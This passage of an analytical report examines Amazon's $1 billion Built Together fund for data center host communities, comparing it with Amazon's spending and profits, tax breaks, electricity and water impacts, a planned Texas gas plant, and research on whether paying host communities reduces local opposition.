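| Falls by 60% | $333 million | None | 0.15% |
| Ends completely | $200 million | Down $133 million | 0.09% |

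So Built Together adds nothing overall if Amazon cuts its older spending by 60%.

Even in the best case, Amazon's community spending would only grow about as fast as its construction. Its capital expenditure was about $83 billion in 2024, so the total for 2024 through 2026 should be about $431 billion. The earlier $1 billion was roughly 0.23% of that, though Garman may not have meant exactly those three calendar years. If all of Built Together were added to the existing spending, the share would be 0.24%.

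It is also unclear what the earlier $1 billion bought. The local grant funds can't account for much of it. Amazon started one in northeastern Pennsylvania with $250,000 and another in Richmond County, North Carolina, with $150,000, the latter alongside a $10 billion investment. It would take 4,000 funds the size of the Pennsylvania one to reach $1 billion. Most of the money must have gone to much larger projects, perhaps including roads and water systems.

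If some of those projects were pipes that Amazon's own data centers needed, then its real gifts were smaller than $333 million a year. That would make Amazon's record look worse, but it would also make Built Together a larger increase over past giving. For example, if half of the older spending was ordinary business expense, Amazon was giving away about $167 million a year, and an additional $200 million would more than double that. This is another reason for Amazon to publish a breakdown of the older spending.

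### How much of the new money has a price

Press reports give dollar amounts for only about $200 million of the $1 billion. About half of that is for the 16 training centers, and the rest is for college endowments, which will pay out only a small part of their value by 2031. Amazon has since announced a gift of "tens of millions of dollars" to Virginia's community college foundation. Some or all of that gift could be part of the endowment money, so adding it to the $200 million might double-count it.

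About $800 million is left for the rest of the college aid, the home retrofits, the schools and community buildings, the water projects and the flexible local money. That could be far too much or too little, because the plausible costs vary so widely. Together, the home and building upgrades described earlier would cost about $30 million in their cheapest versions and about $855 million in their most thorough, more than the whole amount left.

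Amazon can't reasonably be expected to publish a detailed five-year budget within two months of the launch, especially when communities are supposed to help direct the money. But it set the targets for homes, buildings and students itself, and it presumably estimated what they would cost. If it published those estimates, counties would learn much more from them than from the percentage.

### Compared with sales and profit

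Profit is a better guide to what Amazon can afford than capital expenditure, which shows how much it is building. The table uses results for July through September and assumes money came in and went out evenly over the quarter's 92 days.

| Measure | Amount in the quarter | Time to reach $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $75.9 billion | 6 hours |
| AWS sales | $46.0 billion | 10 hours |
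| Amazon's operating income | $28.1 billion | 16 hours |
| Amazon's net income | $20.7 billion | 21 hours |
| AWS operating income | $17.8 billion | 25 hours |

Operating income is profit before interest, income taxes and gains on investments. AWS's operating income is probably the most relevant measure, because it comes from the data centers. At the current rate, AWS earns enough in about five days to pay for all five years of Built Together.

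American companies as a whole give roughly 1% of their pre-tax profits to charity. If Amazon's operating income stayed at the third-quarter level for a year, 1% of it would be about $1.1 billion, more than five times the yearly cost of Built Together. The program is therefore small by the standards of corporate giving, as well as compared with the cost of AI. This doesn't mean Amazon gives less than other companies, because it also gives to other causes, such as affordable housing near its headquarters.

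Gifts and servers affect profit differently. If Amazon buys $200 million worth of servers and expects to use them for five years, it spreads the cost over that period, reducing profit by $40 million a year. A $200 million gift normally reduces profit by the full amount immediately. The servers also bring in revenue. Amazon's managers may therefore see a dollar for a fire department as more expensive than a dollar for chips, even though both use the same amount of cash.

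Amazon's current cash shortfall is a weak reason for giving less. The company is spending $42.4 billion more cash than it brings in because it chose to build so quickly, and $200 million is about 0.5% of that shortfall.

### Local taxes

Amazon's better reply to the 0.1% figure is that its data centers also pay taxes, which can be far larger than its gifts. It cites more than $3 billion in local taxes for St. Joseph County, Indiana, which is more than three times the Built Together fund, and more than $1.8 billion over 25 years for Montgomery County, Missouri.

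The Missouri figure averages $72 million a year in a county of about 11,000 people, or more than $6,000 per resident. Before the project, the land brought in less than $9,000 a year in property tax, according to Pulse 2.0's *Amazon To Invest Several Billion Dollars In Missouri Data Center Campus*. Amazon's separate community contributions of about $7 million come to 0.4% of the projected taxes. For a Montgomery County resident judging whether the project is a good deal, the tax forecast matters much more than the contributions.

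Another advantage of tax revenue is that elected officials decide how to spend it. They can hire teachers or cut other property taxes without Amazon's approval. The county can also take legal action to collect unpaid taxes.

But other businesses pay local taxes too, so paying them isn't an act of generosity, and some of the money covers services the data center itself needs, such as fire protection. The forecasts are also less certain than they sound. Much of a data center's taxable value can be in its computers, which lose value quickly, so revenue over 25 years depends on how often the company replaces them and how the county taxes them. People just across the county line may also hear the construction traffic without getting any of the revenue.

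The local tax deal can matter more than the project's size. The Oregon county that gave Amazon an estimated $1 billion in tax breaks may still benefit financially if Amazon would otherwise have built elsewhere and its remaining payments exceed what the land used to bring in. But residents would need to subtract the tax break before counting Built Together as a gain.

### State tax exemptions

Garman writes that the data center buildout is "being financed without taxpayer money". Private companies do pay for the buildings and computers, but more than 30 states exempt data centers from some sales taxes. These exemptions leave less money for schools and roads unless they attract enough new business to replace the lost revenue.

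In Northern Virginia, a business that buys $1 billion of computer equipment would normally owe 6% in sales tax, or $60 million. A data center operator that qualifies for the state's exemption owes none of it. The operator saves again each time it replaces its servers, typically every five or six years.

In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's research agency, valued the exemption at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. That total covers every qualifying company, so Amazon received only part of it. If Amazon received a quarter, it saved $232 million in Virginia that year, more than Built Together will spend nationwide in an average year. The exemption's yearly cost has risen since then as construction has sped up.

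Virginia would not have collected the full $928 million without the exemption. In a 2019 study of the state's incentives, JLARC estimated that companies would not have made 90% of the exempted data center investment in Virginia without it. If that was still true in 2023, ending the exemption would have raised only about $93 million, and the state would have lost the jobs and local property taxes from the other 90% of the investment.

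That estimate may be too high for Northern Virginia today. The area has dense fiber-optic networks and many data centers, and some companies would pay extra to be near them. If half of the investment would have come anyway, the state gave up $464 million. Virginia can't easily drop its exemption while so many other states offer one. The companies benefit from that competition, and the states together might collect more if they all ended their exemptions.

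### What other companies have pledged

Microsoft's January pledge to cover its data centers' electricity and grid costs has no dollar total, so it can't be calculated as a share of the company's capital expenditure. It could still be worth more to residents than a large fund. If a new data center needed a $500 million grid upgrade, the pledge would have Microsoft pay for it instead of the utility's other customers. Amazon makes a similar promise in the Data Center Commitment, separately from the $1 billion.

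Microsoft also said in January that it wouldn't ask local governments to reduce its property taxes. A similar promise from Amazon might have been worth about $1 billion in the Oregon county alone, if Amazon had still built there.

Osmonbekov reports that Meta has already invested more than $550 million in water and wastewater systems. This figure is closer in form to Amazon's, but because it covers past investment, it is better compared with Amazon's earlier $1 billion than with Built Together. Like Amazon's wastewater project in Virginia, these systems are also partly a business expense. Meta's $115 million for trades training is about the same as Amazon's reported budget for new training centers.

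Google's $50 million for trades training shows how easy it is to produce a small percentage. D'Innocenzio reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter alone. The training money is about 0.1% of that three months' spending, or about 0.025% of a year's at that rate. But it is only one program, so comparing it with all of Built Together would be unfair to Google.

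Amazon's pledge is the largest of these in announced dollars for community programs. That doesn't show that Amazon is the most generous, because the companies count different things over different periods and Microsoft hasn't given a total for its most valuable promises.

### Is 0.1% too little?

The percentage makes it plain that Amazon could afford to give more, since doubling Built Together would raise its cost from about 0.09% to 0.18% of this year's capital expenditure. It can also help show whether Amazon's giving is growing as fast as its construction, provided the company counts both the same way each year.

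But adequacy also depends on what a data center costs its neighbors and what the money buys for them, and neither depends on the price of Amazon's chips. If Amazon gave a county 0.1% of the cost of a $10 billion campus, the county would get $10 million. That would be plenty to equip a fire department, but very little if the campus raised electricity bills by $20 a month for 100,000 households, which would together pay an additional $24 million a year. If chip prices doubled and the campus cost $16 billion, the county would get $16 million, even though the campus's effects on residents would be the same.

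A county also has to consider how much it could get by negotiating. In October Amazon agreed to drop its plan for four data centers on the former university campus in Loudoun County. Potomac Local News' *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn* (2026) reports that Amazon will also give the county 25 acres, worth $65 million, and $5 million for housing. Land is less flexible than cash, but the $70 million total is more than a third of what Built Together will spend nationwide in an average year.

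## What did critics object to, and how did Amazon answer?

Environmental groups were among the sharpest critics of Built Together, and much of their criticism would also apply to a larger fund. Stand.earth, which campaigns against fossil fuels, called the money "a drop in the bucket" and the announcement "a flailing attempt at damage control". Its main complaint, which others share, is that the money doesn't remove the harm data centers cause. Some critics also accused Amazon of buying consent, or objected to Garman treating residents' concerns as myths.

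Stand.earth did welcome the end of NDAs with government agencies. Amazon was already under pressure over NDAs. Days before the announcement, Representative Jamie Raskin had asked Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle how they used them (Gil, 2026, *Amazon Is Making Concessions to Data Center Critics*).

Critics had reacted similarly to other companies' offers. In January, Stand.earth (2026) dismissed Microsoft's community plan as a "sales pitch" in which the company asked towns to "just trust us". Gil notes that Meta had already announced a similar $1 billion fund in August.

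### How a data center changes other people's electricity bills

Garman calls blaming data centers for rising electricity rates "misleading and convenient scapegoating." To support his argument about old grids, he says about 70% of power lines are more than 25 years old. Besides the states where rates have fallen, he cites Texas, where they have grown more slowly than nationwide. He also says Amazon pays for the energy and grid improvements it needs. Earlier this year Amazon signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon describes as a commitment to protect other customers from cost increases.

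A new data center can lower other customers' bills or raise them. Amazon is right that bills can fall when more customers split a grid's fixed costs, because each pays a smaller share. But that only works if the new customer doesn't add much to those costs.

A hypothetical utility spends $100 million a year on its grid and power plants and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours. A data center then buys another 500 million. The table shows how much the utility's other customers would pay per kilowatt-hour toward the fixed cost, leaving out fuel.

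| Situation | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour for other customers |
|---|---|
| No data center | 10 cents |
| The existing grid can serve the data center, which pays the same rate as everyone else | 6.7 cents |
| The data center needs $80 million a year of new equipment, and all customers share the cost | 12 cents |
| The data center pays the full $80 million, plus $10 million toward the old grid | 9 cents |
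| The utility buys the new equipment, but the data center closes and pays nothing | 18 cents |

Amazon's 80% guarantee in Indiana protects customers against a case like the one in the table's last row, but it doesn't prove that Amazon covers all its costs. Inside the Suits notes that the utility's published rates can't be used to test Amazon's claim to cover "100% of the electricity costs" there.

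Even a data center that pays its own bill in full can make electricity more expensive for other people, and no contract between Amazon and its utility would prevent that. In much of the country, utilities buy power in regional markets, where every buyer pays the price of the most expensive power plant needed. Suppose customers buy 100 units at $50 each, for $5,000. A data center then needs 10 more units, and supplying them requires more expensive plants, which raises the price to $80. The data center pays $800, but the original customers now pay $8,000 for the same 100 units.

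### What grid monitors and researchers have found

This has happened on PJM, the largest US grid, which serves about 67 million people in an area that includes Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and northern Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when demand is highest. The price jumped from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and the next two auctions hit a price cap.

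PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that existing and expected data centers added about $23 billion to the cost of the three auctions that cover June 2025 to May 2028. That is nearly half the total and averages $7.7 billion a year. If households pay 40% of that, each household on the grid pays roughly $115 a year. If Amazon accounts for a tenth of the data center demand, its share is $770 million a year, almost four times what Built Together will spend nationwide in an average year.

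Those last two figures are only rough. Customers of utilities that own their power plants bear less of the increase, because the plants earn more too. The auction price also depends on how quickly old plants close and new ones can connect, so Garman is partly right to blame the grid. The 76% rise in PJM prices reported this year was in wholesale costs, which are only part of a household's bill. But for the PJM grid, the monitor's work directly contradicts the idea that blaming data centers is scapegoating.

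The best evidence for Amazon comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose research the company cites. In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), Wiser and colleagues compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. An additional 10% of demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The laboratory's research also links higher prices to infrastructure costs and protection against disasters.

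The study shows that growing demand doesn't have to raise prices. But companies like to build where electricity is cheap and the grid has spare capacity, which would produce some of the same pattern even if data centers didn't lower anyone's bill. The data also end in 2024, before the higher PJM auction prices reached bills in June 2025.

Amazon's other evidence comes from studies done for parties with an interest in the results. The consulting firm Charles River Associates found in 2026 that data centers were generally not the cause where rates had risen, in a report for the Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities that sell power to data centers. Another firm, Energy and Environmental Economics, found in a study for Amazon that a typical 100-megawatt Amazon data center pays about $3.4 million a year more than it costs to serve. That figure could be right but leave out data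 centers' effect on market prices.

Haley Fisackerly, who runs the utility Entergy Mississippi, says Amazon's investment is saving customers more than $2 billion on grid improvements and will reduce bill increases by 16% over the next few years. Bills would still rise, but an increase of $10 a month, for example, would become $8.40.

Garman's comparison of states also depends on the dates. He says rates have gone down in Indiana, and one large utility there did cut them this year. But the state's household bills rose by 17.5% in the year to July 2025, according to the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group. Garman also doesn't mention that utilities in Indiana and Mississippi mostly own power plants and charge rates that regulators approve, while those in Illinois buy their power on the market, where new demand affects everyone's price.

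The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that utilities in seven PJM states passed on more than $4 billion in data center connection costs to all their customers in 2024. Virginia's JLARC found the same year that data centers in the state were paying their full share under existing rates, but warned that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

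Amazon probably covers the direct cost of serving its data centers in some places, and may even lower bills there. In the PJM region, however, data centers as a group are making electricity more expensive.

### What the water average leaves out

Amazon has a stronger case on water. Its average of less than 13,000 gallons a day per data center is low, and Amazon says 24 of its facilities use only recycled wastewater for cooling. But individual sites could use far more than the average. If nine data centers used no water and a tenth used 130,000 gallons a day, the average would be 13,000.

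Amazon has begun to publish some local figures. AWS (2026) reports that it withdrew about 154 million liters of water in California in 2025, or roughly 112,000 gallons a day. This statewide figure is more useful to Californians than a worldwide average, but it doesn't show how much each site withdrew.

Like Garman's 0.5% figure, the 13,000 gallons exclude the water used to generate electricity. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley, estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion, about 12 times as much. Much of that larger amount evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs, which would lose water with or without data centers. The rest is often consumed far from the data center, so it matters more for national totals than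 for a nearby town's wells.

### The gas plant in Pecos County

Built Together probably does less about air pollution from new power plants than about any other environmental harm. Amazon plans a data center campus called GW Ranch on more than 8,000 acres in Pecos County, West Texas, about 17 miles north of Fort Stockton. The campus would run on its own natural gas plant.

Pacifico Energy, the original developer, received a state air permit in January. Amazon's role became public in August, when Thomas (2026) in *Scoop* traced the site to the company through construction permits for three data center buildings. Amazon confirmed that it had acquired the site and planned to buy the plant's power. AFP's *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres* (2026) reports that Amazon is also backing the plant financially.

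The permit allows the plant to emit about 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, mostly carbon dioxide. Inside Climate News calculates that this is nearly 5% of Canada's total. Emissions at that level would make the plant the largest single source in the United States. *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* (Webb, 2026) reports that the dirtiest US power plant in 2024, a coal plant in Alabama, emitted more than 20 million tons.

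Actual emissions would probably be lower, because companies rarely emit as much as their permits allow. The plant's 35 turbines could generate up to 7.65 gigawatts, but Thomas notes that the permit describes a normal output of 5 gigawatts. If the 33 million tons is based on every turbine running at full power, emissions at 5 gigawatts would be about 22 million tons, still roughly the same as the Alabama plant's.

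People nearby would also breathe other pollutants. Each year, the plant would emit more than 2,800 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and about 990 tons of fine particles, which can damage the heart and lungs. The emissions figures come from *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial*, a summary of the permit application by TCEQ, the state's environmental regulator.

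Amazon's reply is mainly about bills and water. The company says the plant "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families", the campus will use water unsuitable for drinking or irrigation, and the project should create thousands of jobs. The claim about bills is reasonable because the plant won't be connected to the Texas grid at first, so other customers won't have to pay for new power lines or compete with Amazon for the grid's electricity. The plant would burn a lot of gas, but West Texas often has more gas than its pipelines can carry.

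Staying off the grid makes the climate problem worse, however. Luke Metzger, director of the advocacy group Environment Texas, told Webb that the state's grid has a growing amount of wind, solar and battery power, so a data center that brings its own gas plant gives up a cleaner supply. Amazon says it designed the campus to connect to the grid later, but gave no date in its statement. The company is still committed to net-zero emissions by 2040 and says it has enabled 10 gigawatts of carbon-free energy projects in Texas.

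Amazon is also exploring solar panels and batteries at the site. Pacifico had planned up to 750 megawatts of solar there. Even in West Texas, panels produce only about 30% of their maximum output on average, so that much solar would supply roughly 225 megawatts, less than 5% of the campus's needs at 5 gigawatts.

The retrofits under Built Together can't make up for emissions on this scale. If each of the 30,000 homes cut its emissions by two tons a year, the total would be 60,000 tons, or about 0.2% of what the Texas permit allows. Three days before Amazon announced the program, the climate activist and writer Bill McKibben wrote in *Amazon Crime* (2026) that payments to host communities would do nothing to reduce emissions, and that Amazon's emissions had risen 16% last year.

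Stand.earth has since started a petition asking Amazon to build no more gas power at GW Ranch and to add a ban on new fossil fuels to the Data Center Commitment. Its campaign page, *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant* by Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon, says that the Commitment doesn't mention gas or limits on emissions, and that GW Ranch is one of eight gas plants under construction to serve Amazon's data centers. The campaign expects about 1 gigawatt to start up in 2027 and the plant to reach 5 gigawatts by 2031. So Amazon could still avoid most of the emissions, though clean power that runs day and night would take longer to build and might cost more.

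### Is it a bribe?

Morales attributes the word "bribe" only to "some critics". Among named critics, McKibben came close to calling it that when he predicted that Amazon would offer "more payouts" and wrote of companies trying to "buy off the communities" where they want to build.

The bribery charge is weak if taken literally. Bribery usually means giving officials something of value in return for an official decision, but Built Together's money is meant for students, trainees, homeowners, schools and local services. Amazon hasn't published any rule that recipients must support its data centers, and many of the eligible places approved their data centers years ago.

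But critics may mean only that the money tempts towns to accept something they would otherwise refuse. That is partly true, because a county that keeps Amazon out gets none of the money. The taxes and jobs from any large project work the same way, though, and few people call those bribes. It also seems fair for people who live beside a data center to get more from Amazon than others do.

A recent offer in Pennsylvania is more direct. Every household in one rural town will get $10,000 if a data center is built, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that McKibben cites. Residents can weigh that sum against the noise and traffic. A county considering an Amazon project can't make that comparison, because Amazon hasn't said how much each county will get from Built Together. Leaving the amounts unstated makes the program less like buying votes, but it also makes it harder for a county to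 tell whether the money is adequate compensation.

County officials' conflict of interest is the more serious problem. Garman's promise to let communities decide doesn't remove it, because officials may still fear losing a fire engine if they reject a permit. Amazon could reduce the conflict by publishing a formula that bases each county's share on its population and the size of its existing data centers, and by promising not to change the amount after a permit decision.

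### Treating residents' concerns as myths

Garman's post announces the money only after a long rebuttal of data centers' critics. Gil described the post as concessions with a warning not to get in the way.

The first two myths that Garman rejects are "Data centers are taking all of our water" and "Data center providers are responsible for driving up all the energy rates". The word "all" makes both easy to refute. Most residents don't need to believe anything so extreme to oppose a project. For example, someone in northern Illinois may think that data centers are adding a few dollars a month to their electricity bill, a view that PJM's market monitor would share.

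Garman says that the technology and energy industries could "be doing better" in some areas, and that people will raise important questions. But in the same passage he warns of "misinformation and outright lies" and of foreign countries trying to trick Americans. Many prominent supporters of a pause are hard to describe that way. TechSpot reports that Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, and Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, had both backed moratoriums in their states. Inside the Suits notes that even President Trump, who wants more data centers, signed an order in August that names them among the causes of strain on the grid, though the order is about reliability rather than prices.

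Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, had been more conciliatory ten days earlier. At an event in New York, she said Amazon was asking "where have we fallen down" and told the audience to hold the company accountable. Angelo (2026), in *‘Hold us accountable’ on data centers, Amazon sustainability chief says*, reported that she promised more openness about the environmental effects of data centers. The NDA decision and the yearly reports on energy and water are consistent with that promise. Amazon answers its critics better with these measures than with the list of myths.

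Some of Amazon's critics work for the company. In June, three employees spoke at a Seattle City Council committee hearing in favor of stricter rules for data centers. One of them, AWS software engineer Patrick Schloesser, contrasted the company's $200 billion in capital spending with its layoffs of 30,000 corporate employees in eight months, Fortune (2026) reported. The council later approved a one-year moratorium.

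The three engineers say Amazon investigated them after they testified, according to The Next Web's *A city hit pause on AI data centres*. Employers can have legitimate rules about who speaks for the company. But if Amazon investigated the engineers for taking part in a public hearing, residents would have good reason to doubt the promise it made four months later to "encourage open dialogue" about its projects.

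## Does money for host communities reduce opposition?

Research on nuclear waste sites, power lines and wind farms suggests that paying host communities sometimes reduces opposition, often does nothing, and occasionally makes it worse. There is no sign yet that Built Together has made Amazon's data centers more popular. Less than three weeks after the launch, Amazon gave up one of its most disputed projects, in Loudoun County, Virginia.

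The economic case for paying is that compensated neighbors have less reason to object. If a data center costs a neighbor $300 a year in noise and higher bills, and the neighbor gets $500, they come out ahead. But people also draw conclusions from the offer itself. They may wonder what the company knows about the noise or the water that makes it willing to pay, or feel that someone is trying to buy their vote. And someone who would have accepted the project for the good of the country may start to ask whether the price is high enough.

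### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

The best-known evidence that money can backfire comes from Switzerland, which was looking for a place to bury radioactive waste in the early 1990s. In a survey described in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents to suppose that parliament, after experts had examined the plan, had decided to build the repository in their community. Asked whether they would vote for it at a town meeting, 50.8% said yes.

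The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident of the host community each year. Support fell to 24.6%. The offers went up to $8,700 per person, but Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) notes that the amount made no difference. In a second survey of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had "crowded out" people's sense of civic duty. Many residents had been willing to take the waste because it had to go somewhere. Once the government offered to pay, accepting it became a deal instead of a sacrifice for the country, and many people thought it was a bad deal. The researchers found little evidence for the other obvious explanation, that the payment made the site seem more dangerous.

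The survey has a weakness, though, because the same people answered both questions, one right after the other. Someone who had just agreed out of duty might have said no to the money to show the interviewer that they weren't for sale, but voted differently in private.

In an actual vote, however, 63% of voters in Wolfenschiessen, the community chosen for the repository, agreed to host the company that would build and run the site, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. But the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, had the final say on digging, and 52.5% of its voters said no in June 1995. In a later vote, 57.5% of the canton's voters rejected a smaller test project. Nuclear Engineering International reports that voters in the host community, which would have gained financially, were again in favor.

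These votes make it hard to believe that payments always cut support in half, but they don't prove that the money persuaded residents, who may have had other reasons to vote yes. They also show a limit to paying only the host community, because people in the surrounding area may have the power to stop the project.

Later research on nuclear waste is more favorable to payments. In a randomized choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept nuclear power if it meant a waste site nearby, and that economic incentives reduced this reluctance. *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities* also reports limited evidence from a 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin that incentives could raise support.

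How people understand the payment may affect whether it reduces opposition. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports that 71% of Swiss people agree with a reward for the host region as long as it isn't excessive. swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation* describes the nuclear operators' planned payments as recognition of the region's contribution to "a task for society as a whole". That wording appeals to the sense of duty that Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought money could destroy.

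Data centers probably have less of that goodwill to lose, because few people feel a duty to host a building for Amazon. Swiss voters, by contrast, had all used the nuclear power that produced the waste. Garman's post does appeal to national duty, though, and if the Swiss explanation is right, announcing a $1 billion fund in the same post could weaken that appeal.

### A larger experiment with power lines

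A German experiment avoids the main weakness of the Swiss survey by giving each person only one version of the question. In *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, Simora (2017) asked people to imagine a local referendum on a new overhead line near their home. One group heard nothing about money. Another heard that their community would get a yearly payment for each household, which it had to spend on nature conservation and the landscape. A third heard that every household would get the money directly.

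| Offer per household per year | Voted yes when the community got the money | Voted yes when households got the money |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |

Of the people offered no payment, 66.8% voted yes. The community payments had no clear effect. With more than 2,000 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an increase of three or four percentage points. The household payments reduced support by about four points on average, a much smaller drop than in Switzerland. This effect mostly disappeared when Simora left out people in cities, where nobody is likely to build such a line.

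Among people who voted no despite an offer, 37% said the money pointed to negative consequences, and only 10% said it was too low. The concern about negative consequences was about as common among people offered community payments, whose support didn't fall, so it doesn't explain why only the household payments seemed to reduce support.

Most of Built Together resembles the community payments, and the amounts are similar. If Amazon spent all $200 million a year in the six counties compared earlier, which have about 977,000 households, it would spend an average of about $205 per household a year. On Simora's evidence, that would change few votes. Amazon's money could do somewhat better because it can pay for things people use, such as a fire station or a college course. In Germany, 21% of the no voters in the community group said they wouldn't personally benefit from the payment.

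### What wind farms suggest about timing and rules

Wind developers have paid nearby communities for decades through local funds, donations and signed agreements. But Kreider, Brush and colleagues (2025) write in *Winds of fortune?* that relatively little is known about how such benefits work in the United States.

Residents are often suspicious of these payments. In *Renegotiating the Energy Transition*, Wiseman, Baka and Spangler describe wind and solar developers who offer benefits in exchange for support, and host communities that take a "jaundiced" view of the bargaining. Accusations of bribery are common enough that Walker, Russel and Kurz (2017), in *Community benefits or community bribes?*, ran an experiment on how to keep them from damaging support for a wind farm.

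A general rule for payments could help reduce opposition. In Scotland, government guidance recommends that onshore wind developers pay communities £5,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity, or £250,000 a year for a 50-megawatt wind farm. Because the recommended rate is the same however safe or unpopular a project is, the payment isn't a sign of unusual danger and doesn't look like a response to protests. A company has a harder time convincing people of this if it first mentions money after an angry public meeting.

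Denmark used to require wind developers to offer at least 20% of a project's shares to local residents, along with other compensation. In *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines* (2020), Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen found that these schemes did little to increase local acceptance.

Local ownership, which Built Together does not offer, seems to have worked better in one German town. In Zschadraß, where the wind project was locally owned, 45% of residents had a positive view of more wind energy, according to ILSR, a group that favors local ownership. In Nossen, where an outside company owned the turbines, only 16% did. This compares just two towns, so the difference could have other causes. For example, people who already like wind power are more likely to invest in it.

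Timing also affects whether people trust the process. Simora's review of earlier research recommends making plans public from the start and involving residents before they feel the decision has been made. Amazon's decision to stop using NDAs with government agencies may therefore increase acceptance more than a grant made after permits are issued.

Built Together falls between a general rule and an offer made during a dispute. It covers many communities and wasn't a response to any one of them, but Amazon launched it during a national backlash, without a formula for what each county will get.

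### What would change people's minds about a data center?

In June, researchers at the University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed more than 3,200 Americans. They asked people to imagine a company negotiating a deal that would give every local resident a one-time tax rebate, and asked how large the rebate would have to be for them to say they supported the data center. Among the 2,642 people who didn't already support one, the median answer was $10,000, according to the institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). But 22% would accept only payments above $1 million.

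If the results are taken literally, a $10,000 rebate would bring total support to almost 60%, including the roughly one in six people who were already in favor. The institute calculates that paying everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. At that rate, Amazon's entire $1 billion would cover 100,000 people.

Wealthier people wanted more, with a median of $50,000 among those with household incomes above $150,000. The typical household in Loudoun County earns more than $150,000, and paying each of the county's roughly 400,000 residents $50,000 would cost $20 billion. These answers are only rough guides, because people might accept less in a real negotiation but have no reason to do so in a survey.

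Other surveys suggest that money for local projects doesn't address people's main concerns. *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (Verasight, 2026) reports a June survey in which 59% of people said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind if someone proposed a data center nearby, and 50% mentioned environmental harm. Only 27% mentioned jobs, and about as many mentioned tax revenue. Polling described by Harvard's Salata Institute found that the strongest factor in people's support was whether they expected the data center to improve or worsen local quality of life. A park or a faster fire crew could improve quality of life, but so could quieter fans, which wouldn't require a community fund.

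The most encouraging result for Amazon comes from a message test by the Rainey Center, an advocacy group. After voters heard about community benefits such as infrastructure upgrades, local funds and jobs, the share who became more supportive was 28 points larger than the share who became less supportive. Hearing that data centers recycle water produced a slightly bigger shift, at no cost. Voters heard only the favorable message, but in a real dispute they would also hear from opponents. A strong opponent who becomes a mild one also counts as more supportive, but may still vote no.

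Some opposition to data centers comes from concern about AI. The institute in Virginia also compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants in a randomized experiment. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their pros and cons, but use data centers to express their views of the AI industry as a whole. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. In that poll, 57% of voters opposed a local data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% opposed one with safety rules attached. The group has an interest in that result, but it suggests that community funding for things like a new ambulance won't reassure people who are worried about AI.

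Most opponents also live outside the communities that would receive the money. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, which found that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one. The rest can still vote for governors and legislators who support statewide bans, much as the voters of Nidwalden overruled Wolfenschiessen.

### How Amazon gave up its Loudoun County project

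George Washington University announced in February that it had sold its campus in Ashburn, Virginia, but didn't name the buyer. In March, the student newspaper, *The GW Hatchet*, reported that Amazon had bought the 122-acre site for $427 million. *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan* (Hong, 2026) reports that Ellen Scully-Russ, a former professor at the university, said it had cited a confidentiality agreement.

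Amazon's initial plans for four data centers and three parking garages became public at the end of July in Roth (2026), *Amazon Plans 4 Data Centers on George Washington University's Loudoun Campus*. Within days, residents were objecting to what a WTOP News headline called a *‘Concrete jungle’* (2026). Students and Juli Briskman, a member of the county's Board of Supervisors, also opposed the plan.

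Loudoun already had about 233 data center buildings, which brought in about $1.2 billion in property tax in the 2026 fiscal year. Hong puts that at 39% of the county's budget. So the residents who objected knew from experience what data centers pay and what it is like to live near them.

On 20 October, 18 days after Amazon launched Built Together, the board's chair, Phyllis Randall, announced a deal at a press conference with Joshua Weissman, an AWS vice president. Amazon agreed to:

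- withdraw its application for the four data centers and give up any legal action to build them
- donate about 25 acres, valued at $65 million, for a community arts center and an indoor sports facility
- give $5 million to the county's affordable housing fund
- seek new zoning for the rest of the site, mainly for housing

The new zoning would rule out data centers even by special exception, Potomac Local News reports, and the county will speed up the application. Randall still expects the application to take about a year. The university can stay for up to five years.

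The two sides describe the reasons a little differently. Randall said she set out to keep data centers off the property. Weissman said his team had approached her and that "we just heard from the community", according to Williams (2026), in *Amazon Cancels Data Center Plans for GW Campus*. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* presents the withdrawal as a defeat. Amazon may also have wanted to avoid a court case. Alnwick (2026), in *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*, describes the deal as sparing everyone a lengthy legal battle.

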